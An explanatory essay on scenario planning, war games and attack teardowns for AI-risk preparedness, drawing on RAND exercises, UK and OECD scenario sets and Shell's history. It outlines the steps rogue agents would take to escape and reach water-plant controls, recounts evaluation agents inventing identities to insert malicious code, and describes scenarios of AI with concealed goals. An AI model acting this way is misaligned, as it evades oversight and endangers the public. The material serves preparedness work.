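# Scenario analysis, war-gaming and mechanism teardowns as preparation for AI risk

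## What the three methods are and what they are for

Scenario analysis, war-gaming and mechanism teardowns are ways of working through an event before it happens, so that the people who would have to respond are better prepared. Armies, oil companies, health authorities and aircraft makers each used at least one of these methods long before artificial intelligence (AI) became a concern. Researchers, officials and AI companies now use them to prepare for decisions about AI that they may have to make within hours and without a close precedent.

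*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one such decision, from an exercise that RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, ran four times in 2025. The players act as the president's security cabinet. A cyberattack has hit vehicles, robots, and water and power systems across the country, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Nobody can establish who did it, but it could be China, terrorists, or AI agents (programs that pursue a goal by taking actions on their own) that are no longer under anyone's control. If China did it, players wanted a forceful reply that would also prevent a move in the Taiwan Strait. If rogue agents did it, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. These responses conflict, because a government can hardly retaliate against China and get its help at the same time.

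Suppose a real cabinet had a year to prepare for something of this kind. A scenario writer could describe two ways it might happen. In the first, agents get loose after a company gives them wide access to its customers' systems and nobody notices a gap in monitoring, and copies of them turn up on rented servers abroad. In the second, a foreign intelligence service uses similar agents as a weapon. The cabinet could test its emergency plan against both scenarios to see where it fails. For example, a plan that begins by publicly accusing a foreign state would suit only the second.

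In a war game, different people would play the Chinese government, the head of the AI company and the electricity operators, and each would decide for themselves what to do. The cabinet might find that the company's lawyers hold back its logs for two days, or that the Chinese government thinks a request for help is a trap.

A teardown examines the attack itself. An analyst lists the steps the agents would have to take: obtain passwords, leave the system they run in, find other computers, copy themselves there, reach the control software of a water plant, and send it commands. The analyst then notes the safeguard that should block each step and the trace the step would leave. The traces may be more useful than the safeguards to a cabinet that can't work out who was behind an attack, because it would know in advance which records could show whether anyone was commanding the agents, and which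 company to call for those records.

### The terms, and where the methods come from

All three methods are meant to improve situational awareness: knowing what is happening, what it means and what could follow, well enough to act in time. RAND's imaginary cabinet knew which systems had failed but not what the failure meant. (AI researchers also use the phrase for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, for instance that it is under test, which is a separate subject.)

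A scenario is a coherent account of a possible, though not necessarily likely, future. Scenario planning means building several contrasting scenarios and checking decisions against all of them. In line with this approach, the overarching finding of the workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios* was that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including one in which developers build artificial superintelligence within five years.

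A war game is an exercise in which people play opposing or interacting parties and their choices alter what happens next. Definitions vary, but most include this link between choices and events. The American analyst Peter Perla's definition, reproduced on Wargame Developments' *Wargaming* page, says that events affect the players' decisions and those decisions affect events, with no actual forces in the field. NATO's handbook lists players who make decisions, friction introduced by the game's mechanics, and feedback to the players on the results. Somebody therefore has to determine the result of each move by rules, dice or an umpire's judgement, which practitioners call adjudication.

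A tabletop exercise is looser. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* describes a facilitator presenting a scenario to a roomful of people with a stake in it and talking them through the questions it raises. The UK Ministry of Defence's wargaming hub places its work on a spectrum from facilitated discussion through tabletop exercises to fully adversarial war games. Where a session falls on that spectrum affects what an organiser can conclude from it. RAND calls its sessions both "games" and "exercises", but they belong near the tabletop end because the events of the second half follow a script that RAND wrote beforehand. Such a session can show what American officials would want in a crisis, but it is much weaker evidence of how China would respond to them, since nobody in the room plays China with the power to change the story.

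"Mechanism teardown" is a descriptive label that no profession uses as the name of a method. It covers methods, such as fault trees, that engineers, security analysts and accident investigators developed separately. These methods all trace the chain of causes behind a possible or past harm to find where that chain could be broken. The ordered steps from hazard to harm are called a risk pathway.

The war game is the oldest of the three. In the 1820s the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, in which officers moved blocks across a map while an umpire used dice and tables to calculate losses. Scenario analysis dates from the 1960s at the latest. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) says that Herman Kahn and other strategists pioneered it at RAND in that decade. The oil company Shell later made it popular in business. Engineering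 failure analysis took its modern form in American military and missile programmes in the two decades after the Second World War, when engineers began to record systematically how each part could fail and what would happen if it did.

### How they differ from a forecast

Unlike these three methods, a forecast estimates how likely an event is. A forecaster might put the chance of a serious attack on the power grid by rogue agents at 5 per cent within two years. A finance ministry can use that figure to decide how much to spend, and anyone can check the forecaster's accuracy over many such forecasts. But the cabinet also needs to know how the attack could happen, which a scenario describes, how other governments might react, which a game explores, and at which step a safeguard could stop it, which a teardown examines. Curi's *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026)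 reports that many people in the AI industry say they expect a major AI event within six to twelve months. A minister who believed them would know that preparation was urgent, but not what to do after the event.

People probably make the reverse mistake more often, reading a scenario or the result of a game as a prediction. Each added detail makes a scenario less probable, even if it makes the story more convincing, so a vivid scenario is nearly always an unlikely one. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, holds that war games can show how and why an outcome came about but do not predict what will happen in a crisis. A game designer writing in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, adds that nobody should expect a game to credibly predict how a new weapon will perform, and recommends using games together with modelling and exercises. Similarly, an OpenAI spokesperson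 told Curi that the company does not treat the scenarios it rehearses as inevitable.

Some scenario writers do not accept this division. *AI 2027* tells a detailed story of rapid AI progress with two alternative endings. It aims for predictive accuracy and presents the story as a best guess, while granting that it depicts one of many possible futures. Readers can judge such a scenario separately on whether its predictions come true and on whether it helped anyone prepare, even if the predictions fail.

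Forecasts and teardowns also work well together. If each of the six steps that the agents in the example had to complete has an even chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded, the whole attack has a (1/2)⁶, or one in 64, chance of success. A safeguard that halves the chance of success at any single step also halves the overall chance. The calculation doesn't hold if the agents can try thousands of times or find a way round one of the steps, but it still shows a forecaster what her overall figure depends on and lets other people see which part to dispute.

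### Why AI invites them

A government planning for rogue AI agents has only a few recent incidents to study, none of them near the scale of RAND's imaginary attack, whereas a health ministry planning for influenza can study past epidemics. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents in one of its evaluations had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and the institute shut down the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article that recounts the case, places it toward the low end of a scale that tops out at a system no one can bring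 back under control.

Ten runs in 122 don't give a good estimate of how often a system in ordinary use would do such a thing, because the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. The case is more useful for a teardown, because it contains the steps that were actually taken, in order, including the point where a person stopped the attempt.

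Another reason to use these methods is that by the time an agency has good data on one generation of AI systems, companies have released the next. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who run a strategy game about competition to build advanced AI, argue that governments and the public will always be catching up with the effects of the last generation unless they regulate the rate of progress or invest in anticipating what comes next.

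AI companies also hold much of the information a cabinet would need. Players in RAND's exercise observed that AI expertise is concentrated in the private sector and that they might need to partner with AI developers just to analyse the attacking agents. A 2026 report in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series therefore recommends that government build its own capacity to evaluate the most capable systems, so that it doesn't have to rely on what developers report about themselves. Lack of inside information also weakens the exercises. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that people with only public information are likely to have a limited or flawed view of what is going on. Many people who write AI scenarios have only public information, so a cabinet that uses their scenarios could rehearse for the wrong event.

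Smith and colleagues at RAND argue that the effects of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks) could be so large, and are so uncertain in form, that the US government will probably make policy mostly in response to crises and specific incidents rather than in advance. Officials can still prepare by learning which questions they will need to answer, building the capabilities they will wish they had, and writing playbooks, which are response plans that set out who does what when a given event occurs. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) adds that some ideas that seem infeasible today will look urgent and self-evident in hindsight.

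This is a judgement about politics, and nobody can test it ahead of time. It also doesn't mean that lawmakers should wait. RAND wants some measures in place early, such as emergency fiscal tools that legislators authorise in advance and that take effect once job losses pass a threshold. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* page lists as a common finding that the tools for a crisis have to exist long before the crisis does. If governments are going to make AI policy in a hurry, whoever arrives with a finished plan may have a great deal of influence over it, and a cabinet that has not prepared its own may end up using one from AI companies. According to Curi, those companies' planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and executives hope to shape the laws that politicians will turn to afterwards.

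### Teaching participants and producing findings

People run these exercises to teach the participants or to produce findings that people who were not in the room can use, and the two purposes are easy to confuse. NATO makes the same distinction when it sorts its war games into learning and analytical ones. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, counts exploration as a third use, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* covers education, training, planning and executive decision-making. The finer categories matter to designers, but the division between teaching and analysis matters most for judging evidence.

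Teaching and research place conflicting demands on a game's design. An organiser who wants to teach officials how hard it is to trace a cyberattack can fairly design the game so that they fail. If the aim is to find out whether officials could trace one, the organiser must leave the outcome open and also consider who took part, how the facilitator phrased the questions and whether a different group would have done the same. Lawfare lists designers' ability to steer players straight to the problem of interest among the method's advantages, but that control can also determine the finding before the game starts.

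Organisers of AI games often want both to prepare participants and to learn from the exercise. Rich Girven of RAND describes its programme as "not prediction but preparedness", a way to rehearse a response before a crisis, and as a growing body of data on how people reason under deep uncertainty. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want their game to explore plausible AI futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Both aims are legitimate, but the designers built the game around conditions resembling a race. Its facilitators' report that races usually develop therefore partly reflects the design, though it may still be a good lesson for a minister.

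The same distinction applies to scenarios and teardowns. A team that spends a month writing a scenario may learn more than anyone who later reads it. Teardowns lean towards analysis, because an engineer who wasn't involved in writing one can still check its chain of steps.

### Four tests of success

An exercise can succeed at four levels, and each is harder to reach and to measure than the one before:

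- participants value it
- they learn something
- plans, budgets or rules change because of it
- the response to a real event is better than it would otherwise have been

Donald Kirkpatrick proposed much the same ladder in 1959 for judging staff training, under the names reaction, learning, behaviour and results.

An exit questionnaire shows whether participants valued the exercise. This is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, because an exciting game built on a false premise will also score well. To show learning, an organiser has to ask the same questions before and after the exercise, and needs grounds for thinking that the new answers are more accurate and don't just reflect greater alarm. Changed plans can be traced in documents, but an investigator must still ask whether the agency would have made the change anyway, since officials who attend an AI exercise often have an AI plan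 half written. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page reports hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and others, but a count of sessions measures reach and meets none of these tests.

Organisers can judge an exercise more easily afterwards if they decide beforehand what would count as success. Hurley cites a crisis-response company's advice to do this, using measures such as response time and whether staff alerted the right people. A security researcher told him that many organisations run tabletop exercises only because they heard it was a good idea, and end up with nothing to measure afterwards. For the cabinet in the opening example, a suitable criterion might be how many hours it takes to obtain the AI company's logs, measured before the exercise and again six months later.

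Everyone wants preparation to improve responses to real crises, but almost nobody can show that it does. A country faces a given crisis only once, and there is no otherwise identical country that skipped the rehearsal to compare it with. Researchers can get some evidence by putting trained and untrained teams through the same simulated emergency and comparing their decisions, or by checking the records of a real incident to see whether anyone consulted the playbook.

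## Building a set of contrasting futures

Scenario planning starts from a decision. Suppose the agency that pays welfare benefits in Britain is considering handing most of its claims work to AI agents in 2027. It would sign a ten-year contract with one American supplier and let most of its caseworkers go. Whoever runs the planning exercise should write that decision down first, because it determines which facts about the future matter. The agency needs to know how reliable agents will be in 2030 and what they will cost, but it can ignore most of the questions a defence ministry would ask.

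The team then lists the driving forces, meaning the developments that could make the decision turn out well or badly, and sorts them by how uncertain they are. The number of British pensioners in 2030 is close to certain, since those people are alive today, so it is the same in every scenario. Forces that are both important and uncertain vary from one scenario to another. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of futures for British policymakers, varies six: AI's capability, who can access it, its security, its adoption, its effect on jobs, and cooperation between countries.

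Sorting forces into certain and uncertain is a matter of judgement, and competent teams disagree. The British set treats some further progress as a near-certainty, so even its slowest future has systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. Four months earlier, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, had treated a near-complete halt as plausible. If a team classes an uncertain force as certain, all its scenarios contain the same mistake, and comparing them will not reveal it.

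### Two axes or many variables

The simplest way to combine uncertainties is to pick the two that matter most and cross them. If agents could turn out reliable or unreliable, and suppliers could be many or few, the agency has four futures, one for each corner of a square. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) also uses four, to explore how AI progress and trends in talent could shape jobs up to 2030. Four stories are few enough for a minister to remember, but they all depend on the choice of axes, and anything left off the axes tends to be overlooked. For example, the agency's square leaves out criminals who use AI to submit a million false claims.

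Morphological analysis uses more variables. The analyst gives each variable two or more possible values, lists every combination and removes the inconsistent ones. When the Government Office for Science made its first set of scenarios in 2023, it started with five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. It checked whether each outcome was consistent with every other, which left 13 combinations, and experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

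Testing outcomes in pairs keeps the work manageable. Nine yes-or-no variables give 2⁹ = 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of values, and ruling out one pair removes 128 combinations.

### From 512 combinations to ten endings

The best-documented AI example with nine variables is *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The centre began with 25 candidate parameters and kept nine it considered roughly independent. It dropped public backlash because a backlash matters mainly by making other things, such as an international agreement, more likely, and job losses because they follow from what AI agents can do.

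The benefits agency would object to the second of those choices, since unemployment determines how many people claim. The Government Office for Science made the opposite choice in 2026, treating labour displacement as a separate variable to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs. Neither choice is wrong, because they were meant to inform different decisions.

Each of the nine parameters is defined precisely enough to be answered yes or no. "Automated AI R&D" means that agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them that way. "Scalable alignment" means that someone knows how to make AI systems share their developer's goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work. The other seven are economically useful agents, guardrails against misuse, a narrow American lead over China, a clear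 front-runner, powerful open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download), escalating US-China rivalry, and a multilateral safety agreement.

The Centre then published four exclusions, which remove every future that has:

- neither automated AI R&D nor scalable alignment
- a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, but no multilateral agreement
- powerful open-weight models but inadequate guardrails
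- escalating rivalry but no automated AI R&D

The exclusions leave five of the eight combinations of automated R&D, alignment and rivalry. They leave seven of the eight for front-runner, American lead and agreement, and three of the four for open weights and guardrails. No exclusion affects useful agents, which can still take either value. That leaves 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 of the 512 combinations overall.

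All four exclusions are open to dispute. The Centre removed futures with neither automated R&D nor alignment because it considered them less important, not inconsistent, reasoning that weaker systems pose less risk from misalignment. Taken literally, this exclusion means that alignment has been solved in every remaining future without automated R&D, which is an odd result of slower progress. Perhaps the Centre meant only that alignment makes no difference in those futures, so one version of each was enough. But misaligned agents could do serious damage in a payments system long before they could triple the pace of AI research.

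The exclusion about front-runners assumes that the front-runner is American. If so, a developer at least a year ahead of everyone would give America a lead of at least a year over China. But if a Chinese company were two years ahead of all its rivals, there would be a clear front-runner and the American lead would be negative, and therefore less than a year. So the exclusion rules out a commanding Chinese lead, except under a multilateral agreement, although the Centre gives no argument that such a lead is implausible. The Centre adds to the confusion by describing the narrow lead as at least a year in its explanation, although it defines that lead as less than a year.

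The Centre says it left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, because futures with misuse are more useful to policymakers. Its published code does the reverse and removes futures that combine open models with inadequate guardrails. This is probably a mistake, since one of the final endings, Decentralised Mayhem, is about hackers misusing an open model. Correcting the code would leave the total at 210 but replace 70 of the remaining combinations with 70 others. It wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the guardrails parameter covers only closed models and biological design tools and doesn't record whether anyone misuses an open model.

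The Centre argues that governments would not make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains from automated research. But governments often arm against what they expect a rival to have, and the Centre's own definition of rivalry requires only that both sides have launched very large projects to win the race. The Government Office for Science evidently considers rivalry plausible at lower capability. In the slower of its futures, AI does not fully automate AI research, but strategic competition continues and states launch frequent AI-enabled cyberattacks.

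These four exclusions cut the number of futures by a factor of about 2.4, to 210. The Centre then used its judgement to cut them by a further factor of about 21, to roughly ten types, by merging variations that did not change what a policymaker would need to decide. It says it expected readers to be able to take in no more than about ten.

Twenty outside experts then reviewed the drafts. Some argued that an arms race could settle into a long stand-off instead of ending in open conflict, so the Centre wrote both endings. It had excluded people with direct ties to industry to protect its independence, which meant losing some inside knowledge. The published set has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff) with two endings each. To explain them to readers, Özcan and colleagues place the five on two axes, the speed of progress and how concentrated development is, and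 warn that the positions are approximate. It seems sensible to use many variables to find the scenarios but only two to explain them.

### Two official sets

The British and OECD sets both describe AI in 2030 through a handful of named futures, which range from a slowdown to systems that surpass people. However, the two sets vary different factors.

| | Government Office for Science | Hobbs and colleagues |
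|---|---|---|
| Variables | Six uncertainties about AI and its effects, scored 1 to 5 | Nine kinds of AI capability, from language to robotics, scored 1 to 5 |
| Futures | Five | Four, with eight variants |
| Probabilities | None | None |
| Intended users | British policymakers in all departments | Governments generally |
| Date | June 2026 | February 2026, on information up to October 2025 |

The OECD set describes what AI systems can do, and its variants explore uneven progress. In one, Forgetful AI, systems reason and create well but can't durably learn anything after training. This is useful to an education ministry deciding which skills to teach, but less so to the benefits agency, which also has to know who controls the systems and whether they are secure. The British set covers those questions. Its two slow futures have the same capability score and differ mainly in how freely available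 the models are and how much harm people do with them.

Hobbs and colleagues attach more numbers to their futures. They start from the findings that the longest software tasks AI models in their data could complete half the time would take a human expert 137 minutes, and that this length had been doubling every seven months. In Progress Continues, that pace holds and the length reaches 24 days by mid-2030 (counting 24-hour days). In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the one before, and the length reaches 2 days. In Progress Accelerates, each takes 10 per cent less time, and the length reaches more than a month. In Progress Stalls, the length doubles only once more, to about 4 hours.

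Small changes in these assumptions can change the date of the accelerated future by years. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10 per cent figure relatively arbitrary. They show that if each doubling takes 30 per cent less time than the one before, the accelerated future comes about in 2027, whereas with 3 per cent it could take until 2034.

Neither set gives probabilities, nor does the Centre for Future Generations, which considered including them but preferred that policymakers take each possibility seriously. There is a good case for leaving them out. Avin, who surveys such tools in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, finds none that reliably predicts where AI is going and values them for widening the range of futures people consider. Yet the experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed expected performance in 2030 that matched the slowing and continuing futures, although they all thought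 a wide range plausible. A department with a limited budget has to weigh the futures somehow, and without guidance it may give them all equal weight or plan for the one it likes best.

### Testing a plan against the stories

Each combination that survives has to be turned into a causal story. Hobbs and colleagues explain how the world gets to each of their futures and add a historical parallel. For the stall, the parallel is passenger aircraft, which got much faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The Centre for Future Generations wrote its stories year by year and let several share the same opening until an event makes them diverge. The Government Office for Science leaves out any new action by the British government, because a future that already includes a policy can't be used to test it.

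The benefits agency can now try out its plan on three of the British futures.

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028. Agents still need people to step in occasionally and sometimes surprise their operators, for instance by deleting documents. The agency has dismissed the people who would have caught such errors. It also pays a price fixed in 2027 while competition makes AI cheaper for everyone else.

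From 2029, AI in Transformation Economy can do most of what a remote worker could do. The plan works in this future. Large numbers of office workers lose their jobs and the agency's queues lengthen, but the agents handle the extra demand, and the long contract protects the agency from a foreign supplier with few competitors.

In the Take-Off future, the most advanced AI systems have concealed goals and significant control over critical systems. The agency relies on such AI systems to provide the income of millions of people and has no staff left who could pay claims without them.

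The agency could instead sign two-year contracts, keep records in a form another supplier could use, and retain enough caseworkers to pay urgent claims by hand for a month. This plan works well in Slow Burn. In Transformation Economy it costs more than the original plan, since the agency pays for staff it seldom needs and may face a higher price at each renewal. In Take-Off the agency could disconnect its own AI systems and still get money to people, though this wouldn't make the world's other AI systems safe.

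The second plan is a robust option, meaning it turns out acceptably in every future tested, even if another plan would do better in some of them. The 2023 version of the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* similarly describes the purpose of scenarios as finding a resilient course of action. A robust plan gives up some benefit in certain futures to avoid bad results in others. Whether the agency should accept that tradeoff depends partly on how likely Slow Burn and Take-Off are, which the scenarios don't show. The plan could also fail in a future that nobody thought to include. There is limited evidence on whether agencies that use scenarios this way make better decisions.

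Sometimes no option works tolerably in every future. The team can then choose one that is easy to reverse and agree on early-warning signs, observable events that would appear sooner in one future than in the others. The agency might count how often caseworkers have to correct the agents. If the rate falls steadily for two years, the world looks less like Slow Burn, and the agency can safely hand over more of the work. If the rate stays flat, the agency should stop handing over work. Each sign needs a threshold, a named person who checks it and an action that follows, all agreed beforehand, or people will explain the sign away when it appears.

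Some of the Centre's parameters would serve as signs. Anyone can see when a developer releases the weights of a very large model, though outsiders have to estimate how much computation went into training it. A threefold speed-up of research inside a company is much harder for outsiders to see, especially because the definition counts abilities that the company has not used.

### How quickly AI scenarios go out of date

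AI has already passed one of the OECD's figures for 2030. The Government Office for Science, citing the evaluation organisation METR, reports that by February 2026, the month the OECD published the paper, the best models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours half the time. That is three times the task length at which AI has stalled in 2030 in the Progress Stalls scenario. If the length kept doubling every seven months, it would pass the two days given in Progress Slows in spring 2027, about three years early.

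This does not refute the two slower futures as a whole. Software is only one of the seven areas Hobbs and colleagues made projections for, and the Government Office for Science cautions that METR's measure doesn't imply the same autonomy in messier work. Progress could also stall later and at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues mention a possible plateau after rapid advances through 2027. But a department that used the four-hour ceiling as its cautious planning case would be planning for AI less capable than what it can already buy.

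The Centre's Plateau scenario has had similar trouble. In *The future of AI*, the online version of the set, Plateau describes a world where investment dries up, progress has flattened further by late 2026, and talk of an AI arms race has largely faded. But the Government Office for Science reports that capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and it expects competition led by the United States and China to continue. Plateau did better on coding agents, which it describes as a routine tool in software teams by mid-2026. The Big AI scenario assumes that China can't match American systems and that developers keep their best models closed, which fits poorly with China's lead in open-weight models since 2025. The American presidential election of November 2024, one of the 25 candidate parameters, was settled while the project was still under way.

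The British experience suggests that the critical uncertainties in a set of scenarios last longer than the stories. The Government Office for Science made its first scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026, so most of their working life had passed before the public saw them. When it reviewed them, it kept the critical uncertainties almost unchanged but rewrote every story.

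Its new set describes broad outcomes for 2030 without tracking particular models, and progress in its two slow futures doesn't slow until after 2028, so nobody can show before then that those futures have failed. The set should last longer as a result, but it gives users fewer dated claims to check. The OECD's figures were exact, so they went out of date faster, but users could also see quickly which future needed revising. A department could still use the OECD set in late 2026 if it changed the slowest future's starting point to 12 hours or more and checked the other figures every few months.

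## Whether scenario planning improves decisions

Scenario planning owes much of its reputation in business to Shell's response to the oil shock of October 1973, when Arab producers imposed an embargo during a war with Israel and the price of oil tripled. Shell (2013) later wrote that its decision-makers were "mentally prepared for the worst" because they had already imagined it. But Pierre Wack, who directed Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981, estimated in *Scenarios* (1985) that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were really acting on the 1972 scenarios in the months after managers saw them.

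### Shell before and after the shock

In the late 1960s Shell used a planning system that covered the next six years and in effect assumed that existing trends would continue. The company thought six years was too short, so it commissioned studies that looked further ahead. One, on the year 2000, concluded that oil would become a sellers' market, with sudden jumps in price. Then a dozen of Shell's largest companies and business sectors looked 15 years ahead and came to much the same view. They expected spare capacity to run out, the world to depend on the Persian Gulf for its extra oil, and Gulf governments to limit production to make their reserves last.

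While at Shell's French company, Wack tried out scenarios that combined two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market. The four resulting scenarios suggested only obvious strategies that conflicted with each other. In 1971 the planners gave Shell's top management four worldwide scenarios, covering business as usual, a tripling of what producer governments took per barrel, low economic growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. Wack thought these were plausible and consistent, but the managers could not use them.

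The planners then asked what each producer government would want. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend if it pumped as much as the oil companies hoped, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. Iran's reserves would start shrinking after about five years, which would make higher prices more attractive than higher output. After going through the main exporters this way, Wack's team concluded that a supply squeeze was almost inevitable.

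In September 1972 Shell's planners presented six new scenarios in two families. In the A family, supply was disrupted in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers came up for renegotiation, and the three versions differed in how the world responded. The B family assumed there would be enough oil, and was mainly meant to show managers how much they were taking for granted. The planners called one version "three miracles" because it required huge discoveries in every oil province at once, producers willing to drain their reserves, and no war or accident that required spare capacity. Shell's explorers put the chance of the necessary discoveries at 30 per cent in each province. If there were only four provinces and their chances were independent, the chance of making the discoveries in all of them would be less than 1 per cent.

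Top management agreed to extend scenario planning to the central offices and larger national companies, and to warn the governments of oil-importing countries. Most of the organisation carried on as before. Wack concluded that he had to change how managers saw their business, and in 1973 his team made the disruption the baseline in every main scenario. They told refiners and shippers to expect a low-growth industry. They also added two "phantom" scenarios in which the shock came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. But the economy was booming, and many executives were reluctant to stop building refineries and tankers.

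The shock came about two years before the date in the 1972 scenarios. Wack writes that the events of October convinced any managers who still had doubts, which makes it hard to say how much the scenarios had achieved by then. Shell then gave its national companies more freedom to respond to their own governments, which Wack says helped it adjust faster. The introduction to his article describes a second success in 1981, when other oil companies were stockpiling because of the Iran-Iraq war and Shell sold its surplus before prices collapsed.

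Later accounts differ over how much the early scenarios mattered. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) say that Shell's later scenarios, in which senior leaders had more of a stake, had far deeper impact. They also say the method took root only after training and a redesign of the whole planning system. A profile of Wack in the management magazine strategy+business counts Shell among the many companies that struggle to turn scenarios into effective decisions. Harvard Business Review (2013) says that Shell's planners and their colleagues had foreseen the decade's crises "to some extent" and that the method was never really about prediction. That fits poorly with 1973, when Wack's team told managers that a disruption was certain. Some historians say Shell also used its scenarios to influence outsiders, including the British government and people who argued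 that the world was running out of oil.

### Why one success proves little

Shell's long-range studies had concluded before the scenarios that oil would become scarce and expensive. Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* also mentions a study at BP, a rival company, that forecast deliberate supply limits by OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. If the scenarios added something, it was probably by getting managers to take the idea seriously. The best evidence for this is Wack's estimate of one third, but he had no comparable figure for a company that had only a forecast.

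Nobody knows what Shell would have done without scenarios. It was already less centralised than the other large oil companies, and that alone might have helped it adapt.

Such cases are also a biased sample, because companies with a success to report are more likely to publish. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, cite a survey in which 38 per cent of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using scenario planning by 1981. If the method were useless, but each of these roughly 380 companies had a 1 in 20 chance of coming through a major shock conspicuously well, about 19 would still have a success to write about. The other 361 would have little reason to publish anything. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* likewise describes the literature as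 full of apparent successes that are very weak as scientific evidence, and recommends studying failures.

### What experiments show about confidence

Researchers have run few experiments on scenario planning. Phadnis and colleagues searched the literature and found three that tested managerial judgement, all with students.

In *Multiple scenario development* (1993), Schoemaker asked whether scenarios make people less sure of themselves. MBA students gave ranges around their forecasts of quantities such as profit margin or market share, then widened them after working with scenarios. This is probably an improvement, since people's ranges are usually too narrow. But there was no control group, and the students might also have widened their ranges after an hour of thinking hard about anything that could go wrong. Schoemaker argues that scenarios offset overconfidence with another bias: people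 find detailed stories more believable than they should, so they take seriously futures they would otherwise rule out.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, got the opposite result in a study that had a control group. Psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades, and those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who had read none. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports a similar result. People who saw two opposing scenarios made more extreme forecasts from each one, and were more confident in them, than people who saw only one, although reading about a bad future should not change what a story about a good one implies.

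These results can be reconciled. The students in Schoemaker's experiment chose issues they knew about and gave ranges, while those in Kuhn and Sniezek's gave single figures on unfamiliar subjects and said how confident they were. A person can accept that a wider range of outcomes is possible and still feel surer of her best guess, because she now has a story to support it.

Phadnis and colleagues tested people who do this kind of planning for a living. They ran day-long workshops at American transport agencies, where shippers, carriers, officials and others judged which roads, railways and ports the region would need over 30 years. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. The experts answered the same questions before seeing any scenario, after working through their own, and again after hearing from the other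 groups.

At a port authority, 198 of 285 judgements had changed by the end of the day, but average confidence barely moved, from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent. At a state transport department, answers changed in 55 per cent of 343 pairs, again with no significant overall shift in confidence. So scenarios moved opinions in both directions, which the averages don't show.

The direction in which opinions changed depended on the scenario an expert had been given. In the port study, 63 per cent of changed opinions about investments that looked useful in the expert's scenario became more favourable, against 47 per cent of all changed opinions. For investments that looked wasteful, 69 per cent became less favourable, against 53 per cent overall. Part of this pattern is built in, because the same experts cast the votes that labelled investments useful or wasteful. In the state study, experts who started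 out certain changed only about 36 per cent of their judgements, compared with roughly 70 per cent at lower levels of confidence. This suggests that one workshop may not change the mind of a minister who is already sure what AI will do.

### What experiments show about choices

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested decisions directly in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. They found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts appear in different words. An official shows this bias by approving a claims system that "pays 95 per cent of claims correctly" but rejecting one that "gets 5 per cent wrong". Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated their own decision quality, and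 people who have just used an elaborate method may rate their decisions highly for that reason alone.

In their final study, Phadnis and colleagues asked 27 experts at a federal agency how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure. The options ranged from committing to specific projects, the least flexible, to setting money aside. The experts chose the least flexible option 65 per cent of the time before the workshop and 50 per cent afterwards. Support for the second most flexible option rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

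That is a large shift for one day's work, but the study had no control group. The questionnaire pointed out which options were more flexible, and the workshop asked participants to pick investments that would be useful in most scenarios, so the experts may have learned which answers the organisers preferred. The significance test also treated 351 answers from 27 people as independent, so the result is probably less certain than it looks. Nor is the more flexible option always the better one. Engineers had rated much of the country's transport infrastructure as poor, and a region that urgently needs a bridge may do better to build it than to keep its options open.

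Unlike the transport workshops, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) compared scenarios with a forecast. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using software that presented the future in one of these two ways. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

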